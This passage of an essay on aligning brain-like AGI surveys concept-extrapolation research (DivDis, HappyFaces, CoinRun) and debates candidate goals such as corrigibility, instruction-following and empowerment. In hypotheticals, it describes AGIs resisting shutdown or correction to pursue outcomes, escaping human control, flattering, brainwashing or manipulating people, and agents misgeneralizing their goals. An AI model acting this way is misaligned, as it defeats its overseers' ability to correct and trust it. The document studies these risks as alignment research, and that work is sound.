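Researchers can already measure rough versions of these signs. They can train several probes on a language model and see how much the results differ. Many reinforcement-learning agents calculate a reward-prediction error as they learn. Language models assign a probability to any text, but this is a poor substitute for the probability of the situation the text describes. For example, a misspelled sentence about breakfast may be less probable than a fluent one about uploaded minds.

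None of these signs would reveal a detector that was confidently wrong, and training several detectors doesn't help if they all learn the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained networks on pictures in which waterbirds always appeared against water and land birds against land, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks got 34.8% right on the combination it handled worst. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, so both had probably learned to rely on the background.

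Average test scores can also be misleading. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, and researchers have often taken this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this pattern can result from averaging over very different examples, which hides groups of related failures. They studied how well models classify unfamiliar examples, not how well they recognize them as unfamiliar, but a novelty detector with a good average score could also miss one kind of case every time.

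Armstrong recently gave one of Anthropic's Claude models a trick question based on the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds and Diogenes responded by producing a plucked chicken. Armstrong described someone holding "one of his fellows" by the neck and arguing that this small, pale, rather stupid creature wasn't human. Claude recognised the story but still assumed the creature was a person. This was a single, deliberately misleading prompt, but it shows how a system can reason well about a description without questioning whether it fits.

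The program would also have to avoid false alarms. Armstrong points out that unfamiliar situations arise constantly and most have no bearing on a system's values. Suppose one thought in 1,000 is doubtful in a way that matters, and the program flags 90% of those thoughts and 5% of the rest. At three thoughts a second, the system would have 10,000 thoughts in less than an hour. The program would catch 9 of the 10 doubtful ones and raise about 500 false alarms.

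### Refusing doubtful plans

The simplest response is to block the plan. Whenever the program detected an edge case, it would force the plan's score below zero, and the AGI would move on to another thought.

The AGI might then find every plan too uncertain and do nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider this dangerous in itself, except in an emergency, such as when the AGI is in charge of a burning aeroplane. An AGI that froze only occasionally could still invent new technology or help design a safer successor.

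If the system froze all the time, however, its programmers would probably relax the rule until it did something useful. Suppose they measure doubt from 0 to 1 and block every plan above 0.2. A plan to cure a disease scores 0.4, and a plan to keep people healthy but permanently unconscious scores 0.35. If they raise the limit enough to allow the cure, they also allow the other plan. Byrnes is unsure whether the remaining caution would keep people safe.

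Blocking plans could also change what the AGI wants. If the learning rule used the forced negative score to update the AGI's desires, each blocked plan for helping people would lower the value of the concepts in it, including flourishing. To prevent this, engineers would have to exclude forced scores from those updates.

### Letting people assign a value

The program could instead stop the AGI and print out its network activity and Thought Assessor outputs. Programmers would use interpretability tools to work out what the AGI had been thinking about, then assign a value to that thought themselves.

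This works for an image classifier because people can look at the picture that confused it, but an AGI's thought may have no such picture. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes warns that people might never understand some parts of a world model, and compares them to the thousands of hard-to-describe habits of a charismatic salesperson. He also doubts that programmers would be fast or numerous enough to keep up with the unclear cases. At the false-alarm rate above, they would have to interpret over 500 thoughts for every hour of the AGI's thinking.

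### A system that wants to ask

People who want to help someone can work out when to ask a question without a separate program to tell them. Byrnes considers giving an AGI the same motivation, so that it could use all its intelligence to recognise doubtful cases and explain them clearly. It could also learn when its supervisors wanted to be asked and when they would rather not be interrupted.

"Ask people when in doubt" is itself a learned concept, and it can break down in unfamiliar situations. The AGI would have to decide what to do if its supervisor were drunk, confused or dead, and whether a leading question counted as asking. Byrnes wanted a safeguard against faulty motivations, but this one depends on the AGI's motivations being right.

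Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that such a system could correct its own mistakes, because an AGI that wanted to be helpful would also want to change any of its preferences that people disliked. He therefore expected "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", meaning that an AGI that started out roughly right would tend to improve.

Byrnes doubts this because some errors would damage the correction process itself. The AGI might gradually change its idea of what it means for people to want something, its understanding of how people communicate, or its inclination to check itself. He once wrote that he wasn't convinced such errors would correct themselves, but by January 2026 he had changed this to say he didn't think they would.

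The disagreement depends on whether the AGI's inclination to ask questions weakens over time, as a simple model shows. Suppose that in each round the AGI's questions remove 30% of the error in its idea of what people want, and new experience then adds 3 points. An error of 10 stays at 10, and any larger error shrinks towards it, as Christiano would expect. Now suppose the AGI's inclination to ask weakens by 10% per round, so that its questions remove a smaller share of the error each time. Starting from 10, the error reaches about 17 after ten rounds and 32 after twenty, and it keeps growing.

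Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. As Byrnes understands him, he thinks that any powerful AGI will care mainly about bringing about certain futures, and that this is incompatible with being corrigible, or willing to accept correction. Such an AGI would resist having its goals changed, like the man who refused the contentment drug.

Byrnes thinks an AGI could care about both the future and how it acts now, and that a wish to be helpful might plausibly develop into such a mixture. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he notes that people have mixed preferences and still developed science and a global economy, so he rejects Yudkowsky's argument that the combination is impossible. He also rejects Christiano's argument that helpfulness would repair itself, and he remains uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

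### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Armstrong's method looks for different possible meanings of a concept before the system commits to one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, argues that AI alignment depends on extending concepts safely to new situations. Engineers train several versions of the concept that all fit the labelled examples but disagree about new, unlabelled ones. They then ask people about a case where the versions disagree, or have the system hedge between them.

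Suppose the labelled clips show only thriving towns and towns in a famine. Two readings of "flourishing" fit all of them:

| Situation | Label | Reading 1: people enjoy their lives | Reading 2: people have healthy bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thriving town | Flourishing | Yes | Yes |
| A town in a famine | Not flourishing | No | No |
| A happy community of uploaded minds | None | Yes | No |
| Healthy people kept permanently unconscious | None | No | Yes |

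The AGI asks its supervisors whether the unconscious people are flourishing. They say no, so it discards Reading 2 and can now judge every other case on which the readings differ.

This efficiency is also risky. Once only Reading 1 is left, the AGI will count the uploaded minds as flourishing, although nobody has asked its supervisors about them. The supervisors might believe that flourishing requires both enjoyment and a healthy body. That reading fits all the clips and their answer, but it was never on the list. A second question, about the uploaded minds, would distinguish it from Reading 1. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so choosing among 1,000 readings takes at least ten questions.

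If nobody can answer, the AGI can choose the plan with the best average score under the two readings. Uploading everyone scores 1 on Reading 1 and 0 on Reading 2, for an average of 0.5. Improving ordinary towns might score 0.8 on both, so the AGI would choose that. But averaging lets a large enough score on one reading outweigh a zero on the other. If the AGI could keep three times as many people alive by making them unconscious, that plan might score 0 on Reading 1 and 3 on Reading 2, and its average of 1.5 would win. Comparing each plan's lower score would avoid this, since the town plan would win by 0.8 to 0.

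### Smiling faces and waterbirds

Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked on the method, created a test called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without any labels for the mismatched pictures.

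Two copies of a classifier that used only the words would average 75%, because they would always get the word right and get the expression right half the time. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* reports that Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. The method averaged 90.3% across proportions of mismatched pictures from 0% to 30%.

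One commenter objected that this was really a clustering problem, since an algorithm could sort the pictures into four groups and combine them in two ways to get both classifiers. Someone from Aligned AI replied that the test was a simplified model of a tool that engineers would use to notice when concepts that had coincided stopped doing so in a deployed system. The objection still matters for flourishing, because nobody can list in advance which features might stop occurring together.

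Lee and colleagues developed a similar method, DivDis. They use the example of a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds, and the correct label for one cow in a desert would show which is right. DivDis trains several classifiers on top of a shared network. Each has to fit the labelled data, and training also reduces the mutual information between their answers on unlabelled data:

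I = Σ p(y₁, y₂) × log₂ [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) × p(y₂))]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the answers of two classifiers. If each outputs "cow" half the time, I is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because either answer determines the other. I is 0 only when the answers are independent. This matters because a classifier and its exact opposite can rely on the same feature even though they disagree on every input.

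On the bird pictures, DivDis raised accuracy for the worst combination from 34.8% to 82.4%. With 4 labelled pictures from the new data, it did better than two other methods with 128. In a simpler test, people could choose between the classifiers without a new label by seeing which part of a training picture each relied on. Engineers might similarly choose between readings of flourishing by examining which of the AGI's concepts each uses.

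### CoinRun

CoinRun tests whether the method can help a system that acts. In this simple video game, an agent gets reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let their system explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins but gave it no reward there. It produced two readings of its goal, "get the coin" and "go to the right". They then showed a person one picture that each reading scored highly and asked which was correct. The agent trained further using the chosen reading as its reward, and they tested it on 50,000 levels:

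| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Has only the original training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both readings | 65.42% |
| Uses the reading that a person chose | 71.70% |

Hedging helped even when the agent got no answer about which reading was right, and getting one answer helped more. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that had received the real reward on such levels, so we can't tell how many failures came from an imperfect reading and how many from the game's monsters and lava.

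More varied training can also solve this problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. Engineers should therefore vary the labelled clips of flourishing as much as possible, but the clips can't show technologies that haven't been invented yet.

A commenter on the CoinRun results argued that dangerous AIs wouldn't need a special method for resolving ambiguous goals, because an AI that can do science must be able to recognise that two hypotheses fit its data and find a way to test them. Such an AI could ask what its goal was when it came across a misplaced coin. But an AGI built to Byrnes's 2023 plan could work out that its engineers had meant something else and still have no reason to care.

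### What later studies found

Methods of this kind depend heavily on the unlabelled examples. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, which pushes classifiers to disagree as often as possible. DivDis worked best when the two features were unrelated in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT when they always conflicted. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best type of network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. This is discouraging for a concept as complicated as flourishing, because asking people to choose between readings can't help if the method hasn't found the correct one.

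*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less precise assumptions. Engineers specify the smallest proportion of new examples on which they expect two classifiers to disagree. If there are 1,000 new pictures and the minimum is 10%, the method finds the 50 pictures most likely to be "yes" for the first classifier and "no" for the second, and the 50 most likely to be the reverse. It then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently about only those 100 pictures.

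Across six datasets, a minimum of 10% worked best when the classifiers should have disagreed on 10% of examples, and a minimum of 50% worked best when they should have disagreed on at least half. The 50% minimum did badly when real disagreements were rarer. Engineers therefore still need a reasonable estimate of how often the classifiers should disagree, though the method includes a way to infer one without labels. The method also assumes that there are natural gaps between the examples that human concepts separate, which Daniels and colleagues connect to Wentworth's natural abstractions. If people's bodies changed gradually, there might be no gap at the point where flourishing ended.

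The method also achieved competitive results on a language-model test of detecting tampered measurements, without using the potentially tampered measurements. This task is closer to distinguishing flourishing from its appearance, but a staged scene could still fool the people who choose between readings of the concept.

Ideally, an AGI would find the disagreement before a new situation arose. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) introduces a way to train diverse models without a separate set of unfamiliar examples. Aligned AI's eventual aim was to detect ambiguity from a single picture, including one the system had only predicted. A brain-like AGI's world model could supply such predictions.

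Armstrong has since sought funding for a larger research programme on what he now calls value generalisation. He wants systems first to recognise when a situation is new in a way that affects their values, then to identify which concepts matter, and finally to extend those values with less and less human help. He accepts that these abilities would probably make AIs more capable in general, and would rather add them to weak systems than powerful ones.

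## Which concept should be chosen?

Even if an AGI could handle unclear cases well, its engineers would still have to decide which concept to attach reward to. Byrnes used human flourishing as an example but considers the best choice an open question. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he adds that engineers could choose more than one.

### What would a good target need?

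Byrnes's writings suggest six tests:

1. The concept is a single unit in the AGI's world model, so engineers can attach a value to it.
2. It matches recognisable situations, so the AGI can tell which plans would bring it about.
3. Engineers can find it from outside, using labelled examples.
4. It is safe even if a powerful AGI pursues it single-mindedly.
5. It keeps its meaning as the AGI learns more and the world changes.
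6. An AGI that wanted it would be useful enough to justify building the system.

The first test rules out some attractive goals. One reader suggested replacing "human flourishing" with doing whatever tends to increase the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes thought this sounded good but saw it as a complicated thought with several steps. Engineers could attach value to its parts, such as "total" and "conscious", but an AGI that liked each part wouldn't necessarily want the whole.

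In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes assumes that several groups are close to building brain-like AGI and that one of them could soon create a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. So he counts an AGI as useful only if it would help end that danger within months. Safely curing cancer would not be enough, because another group could still cause the disaster. People who expect slower progress can accept a less ambitious target. Byrnes also wants a plan that developers would agree to carry out, which excludes anything illegal or outlandish.

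### Human flourishing and extrapolated wishes

Human flourishing does well on the first three tests, since engineers can look for the concept while the system passively watches videos. It is weaker on safety, because a planner could satisfy it with an extreme case, and on stability, because new technology could split it into separate concepts.

Byrnes is fairly confident that a capable AGI that wanted a good future could prevent dangerous rivals by itself, but he expects it would escape human control to do so. It would then shape the whole future according to its own idea of what is good, so that idea would have to be very accurate.

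Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's name for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Its main attraction is that it doesn't make today's moral mistakes permanent. It could also separate advice from manipulation, since advice would move people towards the conclusions they would reach after ideal reflection and manipulation would move them away. Habryka, in a comment on Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, connected the difficulty of avoiding manipulation with his view that a good future requires CEV.

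Byrnes rejected CEV for his plan because it doesn't match recognisable situations. The closest matches in his own mind are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, and he would have no idea how well a given future matched CEV. Engineers using labelled videos to find the concept in the AGI's world model could film people discussing CEV, but not CEV itself.

He also doubts that ideal reflection has a definite result. A person with unlimited time to think might go mad, and different people might never agree. Another commenter thought people's desires contradict each other, leaving nothing coherent to extrapolate. Even if CEV is the right long-term aim, it is a poor fit for a method that depends on finding a ready-made concept.

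### Corrigibility

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *0. CAST* (short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", 2024) that an AI's only ultimate goal should be corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes this goal as empowering chosen people to guide, correct and control the AI.

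Harms argues that one fairly simple idea underlies obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down, so developers would have less to convey than if they tried to specify human values. He also thinks people could recover if the AI learned that idea imperfectly. An AI that was only roughly corrigible might notice itself planning against its overseers, leave them a note and shut down, whereas one with a slightly wrong idea of goodness would have no such reason to stop.

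Harms tried to define the goal mathematically, but a year later he reported that his formula would reward an AI for ruining the universe. In simplified form, the formula is:

power = average of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

The goals v and v′ are drawn at random from those a person might have. f(x, y) is the outcome the AI brings about when the person's real goal is x and their actions express y, and v(…) scores that outcome by goal v. The formula compares the score by v when the person acts on v with the score by v when they act on v′. Harms expected an AI to score highly by pursuing the goals that people's actions expressed.

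Suppose the two possible goals are tea and coffee, and they are equally likely. The right drink scores 1, the wrong drink 0 and a ruined world −100. An AI that always brings the requested drink gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another AI brings the requested drink only when the request conflicts with the person's real goal, and otherwise ruins the world. Its first term averages (1 − 100) / 2 = −49.5 and its second is −100, so it gets −49.5 + 100 = 50.5. Since people usually ask for what they want, this AI would usually ruin the world.

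Harms discarded the formula. He also became less confident that developers could improve a roughly corrigible AI step by step, because a slightly more corrigible mind might need a completely different design. Warning signs could disappear before the problem did, just as a mechanic can stop an engine's rattle without fixing the fault. The mechanic can discover the remaining fault by driving the car, but deploying a faulty AGI could be irreversible.

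Harms still considers corrigibility the least bad target. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks or training runs.

Corrigibility also concerns the system's own conduct, so the first-person problem makes it hard to find with labelled examples. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes adds that each obvious way of motivating a helpful assistant has a flaw. An AGI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. An AGI that takes pride in being helpful may still flatter people, because they rarely find it helpful when someone keeps telling them they are wrong.

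### Following instructions

Herd argues for a related target in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (May 2024). He wants an AGI whose central goal is to do what its instructions mean and to check when it is unsure. He compares it to a good employee, who wouldn't take customers from the company's other product without asking when told to increase sales of one product, or cancel a month of appointments because the boss mentioned needing a rest.

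Nobody would have to solve ethics before building such a system. People could tell it to stop, to be honest about its goals, and to predict the effects of a plan before carrying it out. Herd thinks Byrnes's method could install a rough version of this goal, which people could then improve with the AGI's help. This depends on the AGI becoming more capable gradually, so that people have time to ask questions and change the design.

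Herd recognises that the goal is dangerous if the AGI pursues it to an extreme. It might kill its user after the first instruction, to avoid being interrupted, or take over the world so that it could carry out any future instruction.

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he wrote that the approach was harder than he had first believed, though probably still easier than giving an AGI human values. One problem is that an AGI trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, being told to stop would prevent it from succeeding.

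Herd proposes making the AGI care most about following the next instruction. But an AGI that has shut down can't follow any more instructions, so it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. He therefore ranks three goals: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and carry out the current one. He admits that this ranking feels like a clumsy hack. It would also require Byrnes's engineers to find several concepts and put them in a fixed order.

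The AGI also has to know whose instructions count, recognise impostors and decide what to do if its user dies. Even perfect obedience would be dangerous if the user was malicious or foolish, and the risk grows as more people acquire such systems. A commenter argued that the AGI would have to weigh possible harm to others, so it would still need to understand and apply human values.

Herd thinks corrigibility as a single target would probably be better, because it avoids the conflict between finishing a task and accepting correction. But he expects developers to choose instruction-following because they already train their models to do it.

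### Human empowerment

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that an AI could help people without knowing their values in detail. Knowledge, health, wealth and influence are useful for almost any long-term goal, so the AI could help by increasing people's ability to shape their future. Cannell thinks the values this leaves out are the ones most likely to change, so locking them into an AI would be risky. He expects a capable AGI to learn to estimate its own power anyway, and developers could have it estimate people's power in the same way.

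Empowerment has a mathematical definition, which Klyubin and colleagues first proposed in 2005. A common version is:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a series of actions, S is the later state of the world, and I measures how much information the actions give about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Someone who can reach 8 rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and unlocking a door to 8 more rooms raises this to 4 bits.

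The original version measured a person's influence on what they would observe, but a mirror would give them a lot of that influence without any power over the world. Cannell therefore prefers to measure influence on the state of the world. A naive calculation of this would count billions in cryptocurrency as available to anyone, because some series of keystrokes would obtain it, even though the person has no practical way of finding that series.

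Cannell cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase another agent's options without knowing its goal. In a simple grid world, the assistant opened a door for the other agent. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside so the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the other agent would have fewer options inside.

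Better planning solved the problem in the grid world, but people sometimes want to give up options permanently. For example, a doctor might retire to a monastery, and an AI that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to stop her. Empowerment is precise enough to compute in small worlds, but it may not be safe to maximise.

### A narrow technical task

An AGI could instead want to solve one engineering problem and otherwise leave the world alone. People can often describe such a task precisely and check the result. In the 2010s, Yudkowsky favoured having an AI solve a problem so that its makers could then prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He never published details of the problem he had in mind.

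In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he can't think of a suitable task. One suggestion is to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, because a copied person might be easier to trust than an AGI. Byrnes thinks the only way to do this fast enough would be for the AGI to invent something like injectable nanobots that could record trillions of connections between brain cells. Even then, people would have to get the copy working without harmful changes to its personality.

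Another suggestion is to have the AGI finish someone else's research on safer AI. This would not be a narrow task. Nobody has a list of well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would lead to a safe superintelligence, so the AGI would have to understand the whole strategic situation to work out what to solve.

An AGI that wanted to improve a solar panel might seize laboratories to do so unless it also wanted to "otherwise leave the world alone", which is also a concept, and not a very precise one.

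### Do these concepts rest on a mistake about free will?

An AGI that could persuade people to want anything could obey every instruction and still get its own way. Corrigibility, instruction-following and empowerment therefore all depend on distinguishing helping people from manipulating them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that people draw this distinction using a mistaken idea of free will.

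He thinks the mistake begins when an animal or person surprises us and we treat the unpredictability as part of them. If we can still predict the outcome, we say they want it. For example, we might not foresee how someone will move their hand, but we can tell they will end up drinking their coffee. When we apply this thinking to ourselves, we get the idea of an inner self whose wants have no earlier cause. Learning what caused a want weakens the impression of freedom. Someone who knows that a hormone from their empty stomach is making them want food may feel partly controlled by it.

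Empowerment and corrigibility depend on the idea of free will as much as manipulation does. People are empowered when they can get what they freely choose, and a corrigible AI leaves control to its supervisor's free choices. Both concepts would therefore become less coherent to an AGI that saw the causes behind every choice.

People also tend to call influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes fears that an AGI with some other goal would apply these words just as flexibly, gradually changing social norms to suit that goal while regarding each step as helpful advice.

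In 2024, Harms had proposed, as a temporary solution, penalising an AI for making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage even harmless conversations about philosophy. Byrnes objected that true information can change what people want. In the comments, Harms explained that he meant ultimate values, not plans. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cared about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to install such an abstract distinction in a brain-like AGI.

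Another commenter thought Byrnes was discarding too much. In control theory, a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero, and this captures part of "wanting" without requiring an uncaused choice. A third commenter defined deception as telling someone falsehoods or partial truths that lead them to act on false beliefs in ways that serve the speaker. Byrnes agreed that an incoherent everyday concept can have a related concept that is coherent. These definitions answer part of his argument, but not the question of when it is acceptable to change someone's desires by telling them the truth.

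Byrnes thought Cannell was suggesting that an AGI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend that idea to people. Cannell replied that he hadn't meant this, and that his essay's remarks on such problems were about the exact mathematical definition of empowerment. He agreed that people's changeable desires complicate any alignment plan. He also accepted that an AI trying to increase people's long-term power might sometimes find that manipulation is the best way to do it, and compared this to the relationship between parents and children.

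Demski suggested distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of mind. Many people avoid heroin because they don't trust the desire it would give them, even though they think they would enjoy it. An AI could learn to predict how people's views would change through a slow process they trust. But Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values, so legitimacy may be no easier to find in a world model.

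Another proposal in the comments, based on work at ARC, is for the AI to act only if most of a person's possible future selves would approve, including the selves they would become if the AI acted differently. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone to want a world full of paperclips. The self who had seen it would approve, but most of the others wouldn't, so the AI wouldn't show it. The result depends on how much weight each future self gets. The commenter guessed that the method would fail for extremely capable systems if it relied only on future humans.

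Herd agreed that no sharp line separates help from manipulation but thought people could draw an adequate one themselves. They could tell an obedient AGI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report doubtful cases. A commenter replied that an AGI with another goal could keep people from asking the awkward question. Herd answered that a system that truly wanted to follow instructions would not look for ways around them.

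The replies and Wentworth's argument that an AGI's own parts must avoid manipulating one another make it plausible that coherent versions of these concepts exist. Most of the proposed versions, however, are long definitions or procedures. A designer might be able to write one into a system's code, but Byrnes's plan requires a concept the AGI has already formed.

### Can anyone find a precise enough concept?

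The table summarises how the candidates do on the six tests. The entries are based on argument, because nobody has tried to install any of these goals in a brain-like AGI.

| Candidate | Single unit | Recognisable | Findable | Safe if pursued hard | Stable | Useful enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | Probably | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if the concept is right |
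| CEV | Doubtful | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if it exists |
| Corrigibility | Disputed | Partly | Difficult | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on the users |
| Following instructions | Probably | Yes | Difficult | No, without added rules | Doubtful | Depends on the users |
| Human empowerment | Possibly | Partly | Possibly | Doubtful | Disputed | Probably |
| Narrow technical task | Often | Yes | Often | Only if it limits side effects | Often | Not in Byrnes's scenario |

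A more precise concept might avoid the problem of shifting meanings. Wentworth uses the phrase "True Name" for a definition that captures an intuitive idea well enough to withstand strong optimisation. There is some reason to hope such definitions can be found, because many everyday ideas about heat and motion correspond at least roughly to exact quantities in physics. Byrnes notes that we can be confident a sock is a real thing without having a mathematical definition, but he doesn't think we can be equally confident that manipulation is.

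In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he sets three conditions for a precise target. It must be:

- precise in every future the AGI could bring about, as well as in the present world;
- safe for a powerful AGI to want single-mindedly;
- able to help protect society from out-of-control AGIs.

He associates this search with the researcher Jeremy Gillen, among others, but knows of no concept that meets all three conditions.

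Meeting one condition is easier than meeting all of them. "A proof of this theorem that passes this checker" would keep its meaning in almost any future. But an AGI that wanted nothing else might take over the world's computers to search for the proof, and the proof probably wouldn't protect anyone from another AGI. "A society that can resist dangerous AI" describes the desired protection but is vague, and a dictatorship might satisfy it.

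In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes thinks he might be able to make a brain-like AGI pursue some goals ruthlessly, but only goals that are simple units, are concrete, are easy to measure immediately, or are related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a complicated description as a goal, such as what an idealised version of humanity would want.

The goals that might be feasible to install tend to be dangerous. An AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. One that wanted people to be pleased with its answers in the short term would learn to be convincing, whether or not it was right. People already disagree about which alignment plans would work, so some of them must find bad plans convincing.

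### One concept or several?

Engineers could combine concepts so that each makes up for another's weaknesses, for example by making the AGI value both human flourishing and accepting correction. Combining several assessors can rule out some bad plans, but Harms thinks adding other ultimate goals to corrigibility would probably be a mistake, because those goals give the AI reasons to resist correction.

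Suppose the AGI values each thriving town at 1 and accepting correction at 5. Its supervisors want to shut it down. It will accept if it expects the shutdown to leave 3 fewer towns thriving, but resist if it expects 300 fewer. The more the AGI can achieve, the more easily its other goal outweighs a fixed value on correction. If corrigibility were its only ultimate goal, it would still help the towns if people asked, but it would have no reason of its own to refuse the shutdown.

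Herd has a similar worry about mixtures. An AGI that can think about its goals and remember its conclusions will, in effect, change those goals over time. He expects these changes to be more predictable if instruction-following is the only goal it starts with than if it also has to refuse harmful requests and get high scores on difficult problems.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that the most important motivation for safety is to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, such as escaping human control. This gives a reason to include a different kind of goal, one that applies to the AI's actions rather than to distant outcomes and doesn't require the AI to share people's hopes for the future. It would only have to work in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. For Byrnes's plan, though, it would again require a concept of the system's own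 conduct.

Byrnes thinks that a useful AGI needs both a desire for particular outcomes and a desire to behave well. In his view, people who solve hard problems usually care directly about the result, such as stopping climate change or proving a theorem. But he worries that the desire for an outcome will eventually override the desire to behave well. An AGI that wanted to maximise pleasure and also to respect social norms might slowly change the norms until they permitted putting people on heroin drips.

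Byrnes's preferred target in 2026 is still a mixture, although he expects even this to fail. He would like an AGI that has human-like social drives and wants to understand the risks from advanced AI and tell people the truth about them, even when it is unwelcome. An AGI that cared too much about the future would escape and act on its conclusions, while one that cared too little wouldn't concentrate on what mattered. He tentatively believes that a balance is possible, because some people seem to have found one.
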